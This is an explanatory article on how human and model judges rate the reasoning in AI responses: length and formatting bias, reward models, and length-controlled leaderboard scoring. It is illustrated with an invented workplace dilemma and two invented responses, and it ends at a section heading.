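# Judging the depth of reasoning in AI responses without mistaking length for argument

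## What is being judged when a response is called well reasoned?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, called a response, in answer to a prompt such as a question or an instruction. If the prompt is a sum, anyone who knows the total can check the response. But a request for advice about a promise that has become awkward to keep may have several defensible answers, so an evaluator has to judge how well the response reasons. The evaluator is judging depth of reasoning, which is how far connected steps that take account of what bears on the question support the conclusion. Readers can't measure depth by counting words, and they judge it while also seeing the response's length, layout and tone.

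### Who rates responses, and why

The most public reason for rating responses is to compare models. On LMArena, a website since renamed Arena, users enter a prompt, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site ranks models using a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the votes to assign each language model a strength. The gap between two strengths predicts how often users will prefer one model to the other. According to LMArena, the votes have already changed how companies train models and which models they release.

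Developers also rate responses to find out what a round of training did. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports that training on conversations in which Claude advises a user through an ethical difficulty improved its behaviour on tests unlike those conversations. It also reports that repeatedly improving the quality of the responses in the training data helped, which requires some way to tell better responses from worse ones. Ratings can also decide what enters the training data. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) follow a common procedure in which they collect several responses to each of thousands of prompts, score them all, and train a new model on the highest-scoring fraction. If the scores reward something other than quality, the new model may learn to produce that instead.

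Human readers are slow and expensive, so language models do much of the judging, either by scoring responses or by comparing them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical instruction, which tells the model it is an expert evaluator, gives it the question and the response, and asks for a step-by-step analysis followed by a whole-number score from 1 to 10. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a model judge scored 3,560 one-sentence interpretations of interviews with teachers, while four trained people assessed 60.

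### Scales, choices and checklists

An evaluator can ask for a score on a scale, a choice between two responses, or a verdict on each item of a checklist. For scales, the National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* distinguishes holistic scoring, a single judgment of overall performance, from analytic scoring, in which the rater judges each dimension separately. The human raters in the interview study scored analytically, giving marks from 1 to 5 for accuracy, nuance and coherence.

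Readers who choose between two responses don't have to decide what a 4 on a rating scale means. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked 590 people to compare pairs of answers to moral cases and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to their choices. In that model, a side whose strength is higher by *d* is expected to win a share 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)) of comparisons, or about 60 per cent when *d* is 0.4. However, these choices don't show how good either response is in absolute terms, since the better of two poor responses still wins.

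A rubric is a written list of criteria, sometimes weighted, that a rater uses to score a response. A checklist is one form of rubric. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call a rubric atomic when each criterion is a yes-or-no proposition. *Prosa* (2026), a test of models on real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, uses such a rubric. Its score is the percentage of criteria, pooled over all the prompts, that receive a yes. *MOREBENCH* (2025) applies the idea to moral dilemmas. Experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each case and weighted each criterion from −3, for a critical fault, to +3, for a critical merit.

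*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) recounts that evaluators moved towards checklists because overall scores are noisy. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), model judges agreed far more closely once they all used the same fixed checklist. But checklists do not always work better. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes attorneys whose choices between pairs of answers recovered the order of quality levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely recovered it. On US exam answers, however, a model judge that compared pairs using a rubric only matched ordinary rubric grading.

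The format also limits what a judge can express. Gondara and colleagues gave the same 15,406 responses to three model judges in five formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, mostly multiples of five, so the scale was equivalent to one with about seven to twelve evenly used levels. When the judges could only accept or reject, responses tied for first place on more than three quarters of the prompts. When comparing two identical copies of a response, one judge declared a tie only 42 per cent of the time and tended to favour the copy that came first.

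Whatever the format, a rater has to know which text is being judged. Many current models write a reasoning trace, intermediate text that comes before the response. Users may see all of it, a summary or nothing. *MOREBENCH* scored both traces and responses, and the correlation between the two scores across models was 0.47 with a correction for length and 0.21 without, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. A score for a response therefore applies only to that text and not to how the model reached its answer, since a model can write a good justification for a conclusion it reached some other way.

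### One dilemma and two invented responses

The following case is invented, and so are both responses to it. A manager knows in confidence that a friend on her team will be laid off next month. The friend is about to buy a house. She asks a language model what to do. Response A has about 60 words:

> You promised to keep this quiet, and the company relies on that promise. But if he buys now, he takes on a mortgage just before losing his income, and he cannot easily undo it. The company loses little if he learns a few weeks early. So I would ask HR today to let you tell him. If they refuse, I would urge him to delay without saying why.

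Response B has about 150:

> **Understanding the dilemma**
>
> This is a deeply complex ethical situation that touches on trust, loyalty and integrity. There are no easy answers, and it is natural to feel torn.
>
> **Key ethical considerations**
>
> - **Confidentiality:** Professional ethics places great value on discretion.
> - **Friendship:** Caring relationships involve honesty and compassion.
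> - **Fairness:** Every stakeholder deserves dignity and respect.
>
> **Weighing both sides**
>
> On the one hand, confidentiality is a cornerstone of responsible leadership. On the other hand, friendship carries profound moral obligations of its own. Both perspectives are valid and deserve thoughtful reflection.
>
> **A balanced path forward**
>
> Ultimately, the right choice is one that honours your values while respecting everyone involved. Consider your professional responsibilities, reflect on what kind of friend and leader you want to be, and seek guidance from trusted sources where appropriate. By approaching the situation with empathy, transparency and moral courage, you can navigate it with integrity.

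A careful reader of response A finds a duty, a harm and a reason for deciding between them. The duty of confidence rests on a promise and on the company's reliance on it. The harm is being left with a mortgage and no income to pay it. The reason is that the purchase is hard to reverse, whereas early disclosure does the company little harm. The advice follows from that comparison, and so does its order, since asking HR comes first because it breaks no promise. The reader may still object to this argument, because it gives no support for the claim that the company loses little, it doesn't mention anyone else due to lose a job, and a hint to delay may give the secret away.

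The same reader finds little to dispute or use in response B. It never mentions the house or the date of the layoff. It praises confidentiality, friendship and fairness but doesn't connect any of them with a course of action. Its closing call for "transparency" is in tension with its earlier praise of discretion, and no sentence addresses that tension. Every sentence would still fit if the case involved a colleague's secret illness instead of the layoff. Most of response B is padding, text that a reader can remove without losing a premise, an inference or a relevant consideration.

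Response B is exaggerated, but milder versions occur in practice. In one case from *MOREBENCH*, the trace of Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, included a plan to provide "a balanced analysis that considers multiple ethical frameworks", while a smaller Qwen model set out possible solutions and their consequences.

### Argument, moral reasoning and tension

"Well reasoned" covers at least three qualities, and a response can have one without the others. Stepwise argument is the most general of them. Argumentation theorists call an argument cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient for drawing it (*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, 2025). Response A's premises are plainly relevant, though readers can disagree about whether they are sufficient. Response B has no definite conclusion for its premises to support.

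Moral reasoning is defined by its subject matter. Kilov and colleagues divide it into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, attaching reasons to them, combining the reasons into a conclusion, and noticing what further information would matter. An answer that dealt only with the manager's legal liability could be cogent and still miss most of what matters morally. The verdict doesn't show how good the reasoning is either, because two advisers may both recommend silence, one out of respect for a promise and the other out of fear of HR. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found in a review that moral evaluations focus on verdicts and neglect the quality of the reasoning behind them.

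People disagree about how much a well-reasoned moral response proves about the model that wrote it. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that leading models probably reason about morality better than the median person, and invites readers to test this by giving one any moral problem. According to UAB, where the philosopher Josh May works, he and his co-authors argue in *Nature* that plausible-sounding advice is not enough to call a model morally competent. A reader could hold either view and still judge the response itself to be well reasoned.

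Recognition of tension is narrower. Two considerations are in tension when honouring one fully means giving up some of the other. The manager can't tell her friend everything without breaking her promise, but if she keeps it to the letter, he may sign. Response A identifies what each side stands to lose and proposes a course that gives up a little of both. Response B uses "on the other hand" to set two good things side by side, but doesn't show that they conflict.

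These qualities are distinct from length, fluency, formatting and confidence. Suppose an editor puts each sentence of response A under a heading, roughens the grammar, adds two lines of sympathy and writes "clearly" before the advice. The premises, the morally relevant facts and the conflict stay the same. If the editor instead deletes only the sentence about what the company loses, the text is eleven words shorter and reads just as smoothly, but it loses the comparison that decided the matter. Clear language and good arrangement are still merits. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) places them, together with credibility, under rhetorical effectiveness, which it keeps separate from logical cogency, so an evaluator who cares about both needs to score each one.

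### Why length is a tempting proxy

Premises, inferences and objections all take words, so length and depth often rise together. Response A could hardly have addressed the other employees without getting longer, and no 60-word text could meet the 23 criteria of an average case in *MOREBENCH*. Kilov and colleagues also considered extent when choosing which human answers to compare with the models' answers. They passed over answers of a word or two and, where several remained, chose the one with the most extensive and persuasive justifications.

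Training can lengthen responses for good reasons. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trained models to reason about principles without a special prompt, and their responses were about twice as long as those of a version that relied on prompting. Some of the extra length was necessary, because a refusal that gives reasons and offers alternatives takes more words than a bare no. But the gains did not simply follow length. The Tulu model, which showed some of the largest improvements, wrote 64 per cent more, and the Qwen model wrote 163 per cent more.

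Length also varies for reasons unrelated to depth. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave Claude equivalent prompts in six languages and got responses averaging 266 words in French and 205 in German. Part of that gap may come from spelling, since German writes many compounds as one word where French uses several. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) collects responses that all end in a correct answer, but the text before that answer is short or long, and close to the question or far from it, in every combination.

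Very long responses can be less accurate than shorter ones. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted DeepSeek-R1's outputs on mathematics problems into ten groups by length. Accuracy peaked at 93 per cent among fairly short outputs and fell to 44 per cent in the longest tenth. Harder problems probably draw longer attempts, so the extra text may not have caused the errors, but anyone who treated DeepSeek-R1's longest attempts as its best would still have been misled. For another model, accuracy hardly varied with length.

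### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent ratings are across raters or repetitions, and validity is whether they measure the quality the evaluator means to measure. A rater who adds a point for every heading will give response B the same high mark on Monday and on Friday, so the ratings are very reliable but not valid as a measure of reasoning. The points for headings add what NCME calls construct-irrelevant variance, the part of the variation in scores that comes from extraneous factors.

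*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge of this kind to a thermometer stuck at one reading and introduces a test for it. Seven model judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, before and after small edits. Some edits, such as reordering clauses, did not change the correct verdict. Others did, for example by widening the population a claim covered or deleting a hedge. When the judges were set to be steady under the harmless edits, their verdicts held in 94.5 per cent of those cases, but changed in only 31.9 per cent of the cases where they should have. All seven were worse at detecting a claim that had become more confident than one that had become broader. They usually missed edits such as replacing "may improve" with "substantially and consistently improves", which adds no evidence.

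## How far does length sway human and model judges?

A judge has length bias if it tends to favour longer text even when the extra length adds nothing of value. Long responses often contain more argument, so a judge that usually prefers them may not have this bias. Testing for it requires varying the length while keeping the content as constant as possible, which few experiments do cleanly. This section covers human readers first because the research on them suggests why length would sway a judge at all.

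### Readers who don't or can't check

Readers with little time or interest can judge a message by a rule of thumb, such as that more arguments make a stronger case. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo (1984) in which people who seemed to rely on such rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. Wood and colleagues expected argument quality to have little effect on these readers, because telling good arguments from bad takes closer attention.

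A message with nine distinct arguments may deserve more agreement, since the arguments are not padding. But a rater with fifty responses to score by the end of the afternoon may well count points instead of reading them. In the manager's case, such a rater would find three bulleted considerations, two sides and a recommended path in response B, and only a short paragraph in response A.

Length also strongly influences how people judge essays, but researchers disagree about whether it is part of writing skill or a source of marking error. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, analysed a large set of essays scored by highly trained raters and found an effect of length beyond what the writers' language proficiency explained. This doesn't settle the dispute, since a student may write more because he has more to say, whatever his language proficiency.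 But it suggests that training raters is not enough to separate length from scores.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied length directly. In its second experiment, 179 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with answers from one of three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o) and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice on academic subjects or trivia. Each answer came in one of nine versions, combining three levels of expressed confidence with three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest versions, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the stated level of confidence. The researchers spread the versions evenly over the questions, so a longer explanation did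 not indicate that an answer was right.

Participants nevertheless trusted the answers with long explanations more. The Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the data are if a difference exists than if it doesn't, was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short explanations against none. But long explanations did not make participants better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the chance that a participant had more confidence in the right one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is guessing. The Bayes factor for that comparison was 0.23, moderate evidence that there was no difference.

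The long explanations contained reasons that the briefest versions lacked, so they were not pure padding. But most participants didn't know enough to check those reasons. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time, and when they overruled it they were right in only a third of cases. The experiments therefore show how length affects readers who can't evaluate the content. A rater who understands the manager's dilemma is better able to evaluate a response to it, though perhaps not if the question concerns employment law.

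Readers notice some flaws without expert knowledge. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which adding an explanation made people rely more on both correct and wrong answers. But when the explanation contradicted itself, people relied on wrong answers less than they did with a consistent explanation or none.

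### Does length hide errors?

If long text makes readers less critical, they should miss more errors in it. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 professionals in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. Each participant judged 15 GPT-5 outputs on items adapted from the Watson–Glaser test, a widely used test of critical thinking. Each output had a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight outputs were correct. In the other seven, the researchers left the analysis intact and planted an error in the conclusion.

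They then sorted the outputs into short, medium and long thirds. They estimated that participants rejected wrong outputs 25 per cent of the time when they were short, 54 per cent when medium and 31 per cent when long. Length made little difference for correct outputs, which participants judged correctly an estimated 71 to 81 per cent of the time.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be best, but the evidence is weak. The 95 per cent intervals overlap, running from 13 to 42 per cent for short outputs, 36 to 71 for medium and 17 to 49 for long. Only seven outputs were wrong, an average of little more than two per length group. Each item appeared at only one length, so one or two easy items in the medium group could produce the same pattern. The analysis allowed for differences in difficulty between items, but with so few items it can do little to separate the effect of difficulty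 from that of length.

The planted errors were also of a kind that participants could catch by comparing the last line with the steps before it. One remarked that the breakdown seemed fine until "a switch at the end". Someone rating depth of reasoning has to find flaws that are harder to spot, such as a missing premise or an inference that doesn't follow, and the experiment didn't test whether length hides those. The longest output had only 150 words, about the length of response B, and real responses are often longer.

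### Padding a response and cutting one short

Researchers can run far more comparisons with model judges than with people, and can design the pairs themselves. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five model judges on two kinds of pair that differ in length. Each of the 50 expansion pairs contains an ordinary answer and a version that Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded with elaboration but no new facts. The shorter responses average 64 words and the longer ones 178, and the questions cover mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual matters and following instructions. Each of the 25 truncation pairs contains a full answer, averaging 485 words, and the same answer cut off about two-fifths of the way through. The extra text is mostly filler in the expansion pairs but part of the answer in the truncation pairs.

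The judge could choose either response or declare a tie. For the expansion pairs, where a tie is the right verdict, Soumik calculated a signed score:

*b* = P(judge prefers the longer response) − P(judge prefers the shorter response)

The score runs from −1, if the judge always prefers the shorter response, to +1, if it always prefers the longer. Ties count towards neither response. Llama 3.3's score of +0.44, for example, means that the longer response won 22 more of the 50 pairs than the shorter one did. The table gives the scores under three ways of prompting the judge, and a formatting score that Soumik calculated in the same way.

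| Judge | Length: basic prompt | Length: step-by-step analysis | Length: analysis plus rubric | Markdown: basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | +0.68 |

A list of claims early in the paper gives the length score as negative for every judge. But in the detailed results, which correct an earlier confusion between a response's position and its length, the score is positive for three of the five judges under the basic prompt.

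With only fifty pairs, the margin of error on such a score is about ±0.25 or a little more, unless a judge declares a great many ties. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer responses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a borderline case. Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise responses, but the net difference of six pairs behind that claim is compatible with no preference.

In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original answer. Soumik kept these pairs and counted the original as the longer response, so a positive score can't come entirely from a liking for filler.

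Each of the five judges chose the complete answer in 22 to 25 of the 25 truncation pairs. A judge that always picked the longer text would get every pair right, so this result alone doesn't show whether a judge attends to content. It does show that Claude and GPT-4o, whose scores on the expansion pairs were near zero or slightly negative, don't simply prefer short text, because a judge that did would have failed here. Still, an answer that stops well before the halfway point has an obvious defect. A judge could notice that and still miss the deletion of one sentence from response A, the one about what the company loses.

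### The prompt can change the direction

The scores in the table also depend on the instructions to the judge. Claude and GPT-4o had slightly negative length scores under the basic prompt, but positive ones when Soumik asked for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. Their scores rose a little further when he combined that analysis with a rubric and ran each comparison in both orders. The rubric can't be the main cause of the increase, since GPT-4o's score rose almost as much without it. It may still contribute, because its five criteria include completeness and reasoning depth, and a judge looking for either may find more to credit in a longer response.

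These prompts were acceptable by the usual standard of agreement with human judges. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human choices between paired responses, the combined prompt raised Claude's agreement with those choices from 58 to 69.5 per cent. It also moved Claude's length score from −0.12 to +0.14. An evaluator who picks a judging prompt by its agreement with people may therefore pick one that favours length more, perhaps because people's choices lean that way too.

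Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, seem to find the opposite. They took pairs with a verifiably better response, had another model make the worse response more verbose, and gave the pairs to Qwen 3 4B, a small judge. Its consistency score was 73.9 when it gave a verdict at once and 83.5 when it wrote a reasoning trace first. The padded response in these pairs is often wrong, and a judge that works through the problem may discover the error. Soumik's expansion pairs contain no such error. A judge told to analyse two equivalent responses may list what the longer one includes, and then count the list in its favour. The two findings are consistent if reasoning helps a judge resist padding when the padding surrounds a detectable mistake, but has little effect or even does harm when there is no such mistake.

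### Headings, bullets and bold type

Markdown is a notation that chat programs display as headings, bullet points and bold type. Soumik put the same content into markdown and into plain prose for 50 questions, and showed the judges each pair in both orders. Every judge except Llama favored markdown more strongly than it favored length, and the difference was very large for Claude.

Markdown can make text easier to read, so a preference for it isn't automatically a bias. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each chose the version they would rather read and use in 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57 per cent of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90, Claude 83, Llama 73 and GPT-4o 53. The gap between the annotators and the first three models is too big to be explained by the small sample of pairs. But two annotators, one of them the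 researcher, can't represent readers in general, and they agreed with each other on only 53 per cent of the pairs, barely more than chance. They may also have been answering a somewhat different question from the model judges, which had to pick the better response.

The preference for markdown varied with the subject. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown every time on mathematics questions. Claude was evenly split on creative writing, and GPT-4o favoured prose there by 0.45. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may help readers of technical answers. No group of questions dealt with moral advice, so it isn't clear how much response B would gain from its bold headings and bullets.

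Asking for a step-by-step analysis lowered the markdown score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same instruction changed Claude's slight preference for shorter responses to a slight preference for longer ones. An evaluator who changes the prompt to reduce one bias should therefore measure the other again.

### Why a study of 21 judges found almost no effect

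Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report a result that looks incompatible with Soumik's. They tested 21 judges, including all five of his, and found a verbosity bias below 0.011 for every one. Llama 3.3's bias was 0.44 in Soumik's test and 0.0011 in theirs.

The two numbers measure different things. Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict across 2,391 ordinary comparisons from MT-Bench, in which the responses differ in accuracy, relevance and much else besides length. A correlation of 1 would mean that the verdict rose in exact proportion to the difference in length, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relation.

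A judge can have a strong length bias and still produce a correlation of zero on pairs like these. Suppose that in 100 comparisons, all with the same gap in length, the shorter response is clearly better in 50, the longer is clearly better in 30, and the two are equally good in 20. A judge that always picks the better response, and the longer one when they are equal, will choose the longer response 50 times and the shorter one 50 times, so the correlation is zero. On Soumik's measure, the 20 equal pairs alone would give this judge the maximum score of +1.

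That example also shows a limit of Soumik's score. When two responses have nearly equal content, even a slight preference for length can decide the verdict. A high score therefore shows which length a judge favors in close cases, but not how much padding a poor response would need to beat a good one.

Cancellation of this sort could explain a tiny correlation for one judge, but is unlikely to explain tiny correlations for 21 judges whose leanings differ as much as those of Soumik's five. The correlations are smaller than one would expect even from judges with no length bias. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone typically moves a correlation about 0.02 away from zero, yet most of the 21 were below 0.005. The calculation may be responsible. Norman and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, and if the sign of the length difference stayed the same when the responses changed places, the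 two halves of the data would largely cancel out, whatever the judge preferred. Until someone rules that out, the figures are weak evidence that these judges ignore length.

Norman and colleagues used a single comparison prompt and suppressed the reasoning traces of models that normally write them. They don't claim that the bias has disappeared under other rubrics or tasks, but they recommend that people who validate judges with standard comparison prompts stop giving verbosity bias prominence. Soumik's results count against that advice for anyone whose prompt asks for analysis or mentions depth. The newest judges in the study date from March 2026, so an evaluator with a later model needs to run a new test.

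### Reward models can lean either way

A reward model is a judge that scores a response with a single number, usually after training on people's choices between responses. Developers use reward models to train other models or to pick the best of several responses. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where a response can become longer while its answer stays correct. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a concise correct one and a verbose correct one, which averaged 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

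| Reward model | Concise correct answer (%) | Verbose correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |

A model without length bias would have the same figure in both columns. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, favors longer answers. It does no better than chance when the answers are similar in length, and seems competent only when the correct answer is much longer. Someone who tested it only on pairs like Soumik's truncation pairs might think it was a good judge.

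The four newer models showed the opposite tendency, more often preferring an incorrect but shorter answer when the correct one became longer. Fein and colleagues point out that developers had curated these models' training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. Part of the drop may instead come from confused or mistaken steps in the verbose versions, which a fairly small model wrote. Still, a drop of 25 percentage points, as with the AllenAI model, would be serious when assessing reasoning, because explaining each step takes extra words.

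Skywork-Llama-8B is another example of how a simple correlation can mislead. Its scores correlated with length at 0.27 on a benchmark of varied responses, but it gave verbose answers lower scores on the mathematics problems, where the researchers held correctness fixed. Both results can be true if the longer responses in the benchmark tended to be better. An evaluator who saw only the correlation would try to reduce a preference for length in a model that already penalises padding.

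### Testing the judge in use

The direction of length bias differs between judges and can change with the prompt. Soumik's formatting results suggest that the subject also matters, and none of these experiments tested ratings of moral advice. An evaluator therefore has to measure the bias for their own judge and task, using the same model version and prompt that will produce the real ratings.

Soumik's expansion pairs are a good model for such a test. The evaluator makes padded copies of responses from the actual evaluation and, as an added precaution, a person checks that each copy is longer and that the added text is only padding. In the manager's case, the padded copy could be response A with response B's opening remarks about trust, loyalty and integrity in front of it. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the evaluator calculates *b*. If the judge scores responses separately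 instead of comparing them, the evaluator can use the average difference between the scores of the padded and original versions. With few ties, it takes nearly 400 pairs to bring the margin of error down to 0.1, but 50 are enough to detect a bias as large as Llama's.

A harder set of pairs can show how much the bias matters when the responses differ in substance. The evaluator removes something important from a response, such as response A's comparison between the company's loss and the friend's, then pads the rest until it is longer than the original. A judge that prefers the padded version has given more weight to length than to a missing step in the argument. The evaluator can test human raters the same way by mixing these pairs into the raters' ordinary work, and the results of Steyvers and colleagues give no reason to assume they would pass.

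## How can length be taken out of a score without taking out substance?

An evaluator who finds that a judge favours long responses will want to correct the scores. The difficulty is that argument and padding both make a response longer. Argument also raises the score directly, whereas padding raises it only if the judge rewards length. A causal diagram of this, in which an arrow means "affects", has four arrows:

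argument → score; argument → length; padding → length; length → score

The evaluator wants to remove the judge's bias toward length from the score while keeping the effect of substance. But the data usually contain only lengths and scores, and these rise together both when the judge is biased and when the longer responses are better.

Responses A and B to the manager's dilemma, along with a fuller version of response A, can serve as a test of a length correction. Suppose the fuller version has about 150 words, like response B, and uses the extra space to consider the other employees who will lose their jobs and the risk that a hint to delay gives the secret away. A good correction should remove whatever response B's score gained from padding, while keeping what the fuller version's score gained from its extra argument.

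### Predicting the result at equal length

In AlpacaEval, a model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, respond to the same 805 instructions. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares each pair of responses and gives the probability that the model's is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if the two responses had the same length.

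They first fitted a logistic regression, which turns a sum of terms into a probability. For model *m*, baseline *b* and instruction *x*, it is:

P(judge prefers *m*) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]

Here logistic(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). The θ terms are the overall strengths of the two models. ΔL is the length of the model's response minus the length of the baseline's, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the weight the regression gives to length for this model. The tanh function flattens large differences, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and even the largest difference counts as no more than 1. In the last term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ terms let difficulty affect the two models differently.

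The second step is to set ΔL to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions. The result is the length-controlled win rate. For example, if θ_m − θ_b is −0.4, φ is 1 and the instruction term is zero, the regression predicts that the model wins 59 per cent of the time when its response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and 40 per cent of the time when the two are the same length.

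The correction made it much harder to raise an AlpacaEval score by asking for longer responses. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the results with its own standard responses. The ordinary win rates were 22.9 per cent for the concise responses and 64.3 per cent for the detailed ones. With length controlled, they were 41.9 and 51.6 per cent. The concise responses still scored below 50 per cent, perhaps because the correction left some length bias or because some of them omitted things that mattered.

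The corrected ranking of models also agreed better with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although a difference of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Agreement with Arena is limited evidence that the correction isolates substance, because voters may reward length too.

### When the longer response is better

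The central objection to this method is that length is partly an effect of having more to say. Suppose a judge has no length bias. On half the instructions, a model writes about as much as the baseline and wins 50 per cent of the time. On the other half, it has more to say, writes more, and wins 70 per cent of the time because its arguments are better. Its overall win rate of 60 per cent accurately reflects the quality of its responses. But a regression that includes only model strength and length will attribute the whole improvement to length and give a length-controlled win rate of 50 per cent.

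A judge that rewarded padding on those same instructions could produce identical data, and then 50 would be the right answer. The instruction term separates the two cases only to the extent that the baseline's difficulty with an instruction explains why the model did better on it. Dubois and colleagues describe length as an undesirable mediator, meaning a step through which a model affects the judge's preference without being better. That description fits padding, but when a model writes more because it has found another relevant consideration, part of the statistical effect of length comes from that consideration.

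The same thing happens with the test responses. Suppose a judge prefers response B to response A 60 per cent of the time, and the fuller version of A to the original 65 per cent of the time. If a regression fitted to many other pairs estimates the effect of 90 extra words at 0.8 on the logistic scale, the corrected figures are 40 per cent for response B and 45 per cent for the fuller version. The first correction may be right, but the second ranks a better argument below a worse one, because the regression deducts the same amount for any 90 extra words.

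It is also unclear what "the same length" would mean for a particular pair of responses. Someone could lengthen response A to 150 words by adding either more considerations or more sympathy, and the two additions would deserve different scores. Dubois and colleagues call it a simplifying assumption that an evaluator wants to compare models as if their responses were equally long.

A developer can also exploit the prediction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except where a response was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to short length and predicted far more wins at equal length. The ordinary win rate was 3.7 per cent, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9 per cent. The published method includes a penalty on large values of the length coefficient φ, which reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2 per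 cent.

### Style control on public leaderboards

Arena uses a similar regression for human votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists to the Bradley–Terry model as style features. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, published the first version in August 2024. Each feature has one coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval's φ is specific to the model under test.

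Li and colleagues divide the difference in length between two responses by their combined length. The result is 0.02 for a response of 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process) compared with one of 500, and 0.33 for one of 40 tokens compared with one of 20, so the same 20-token difference counts for much more between short responses. For response B compared with response A, the result would be about 0.43, counting in words.

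Length had the largest effect of the four features. When style was controlled for, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues warn that the analysis is observational, and that length may correlate with quality in ways the analysis doesn't capture. For example, a step-by-step explanation makes the response to a reasoning question both longer and better. This is close to the typical case for an evaluator of reasoning depth.

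Style control has since become routine. A third-party tracker, LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, lists it as the default view of Arena's text leaderboard in late October 2026. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, markdown and loading time. But a correction that suits one kind of task may not suit another. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the site made the uncorrected ranking the default for models that search the web in August 2025, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 the site added two terms to the regression for several leaderboards, one for a preference for the response on the left and one for models from the same company as those that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation.

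When Arena introduced a factuality leaderboard in July 2026, it wrote that there is nothing incorrect about rewarding style, since communicating well is part of a chat model's job. Its greater worry was that an attractive response could hide errors. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), the new leaderboard therefore combines people's preferences with an opt-in check of whether the claims in a response are true. This measures accuracy directly instead of penalizing style as a sign of inaccuracy. An evaluator of reasoning could do the same by checking the inferences.

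### Dividing the score by the length

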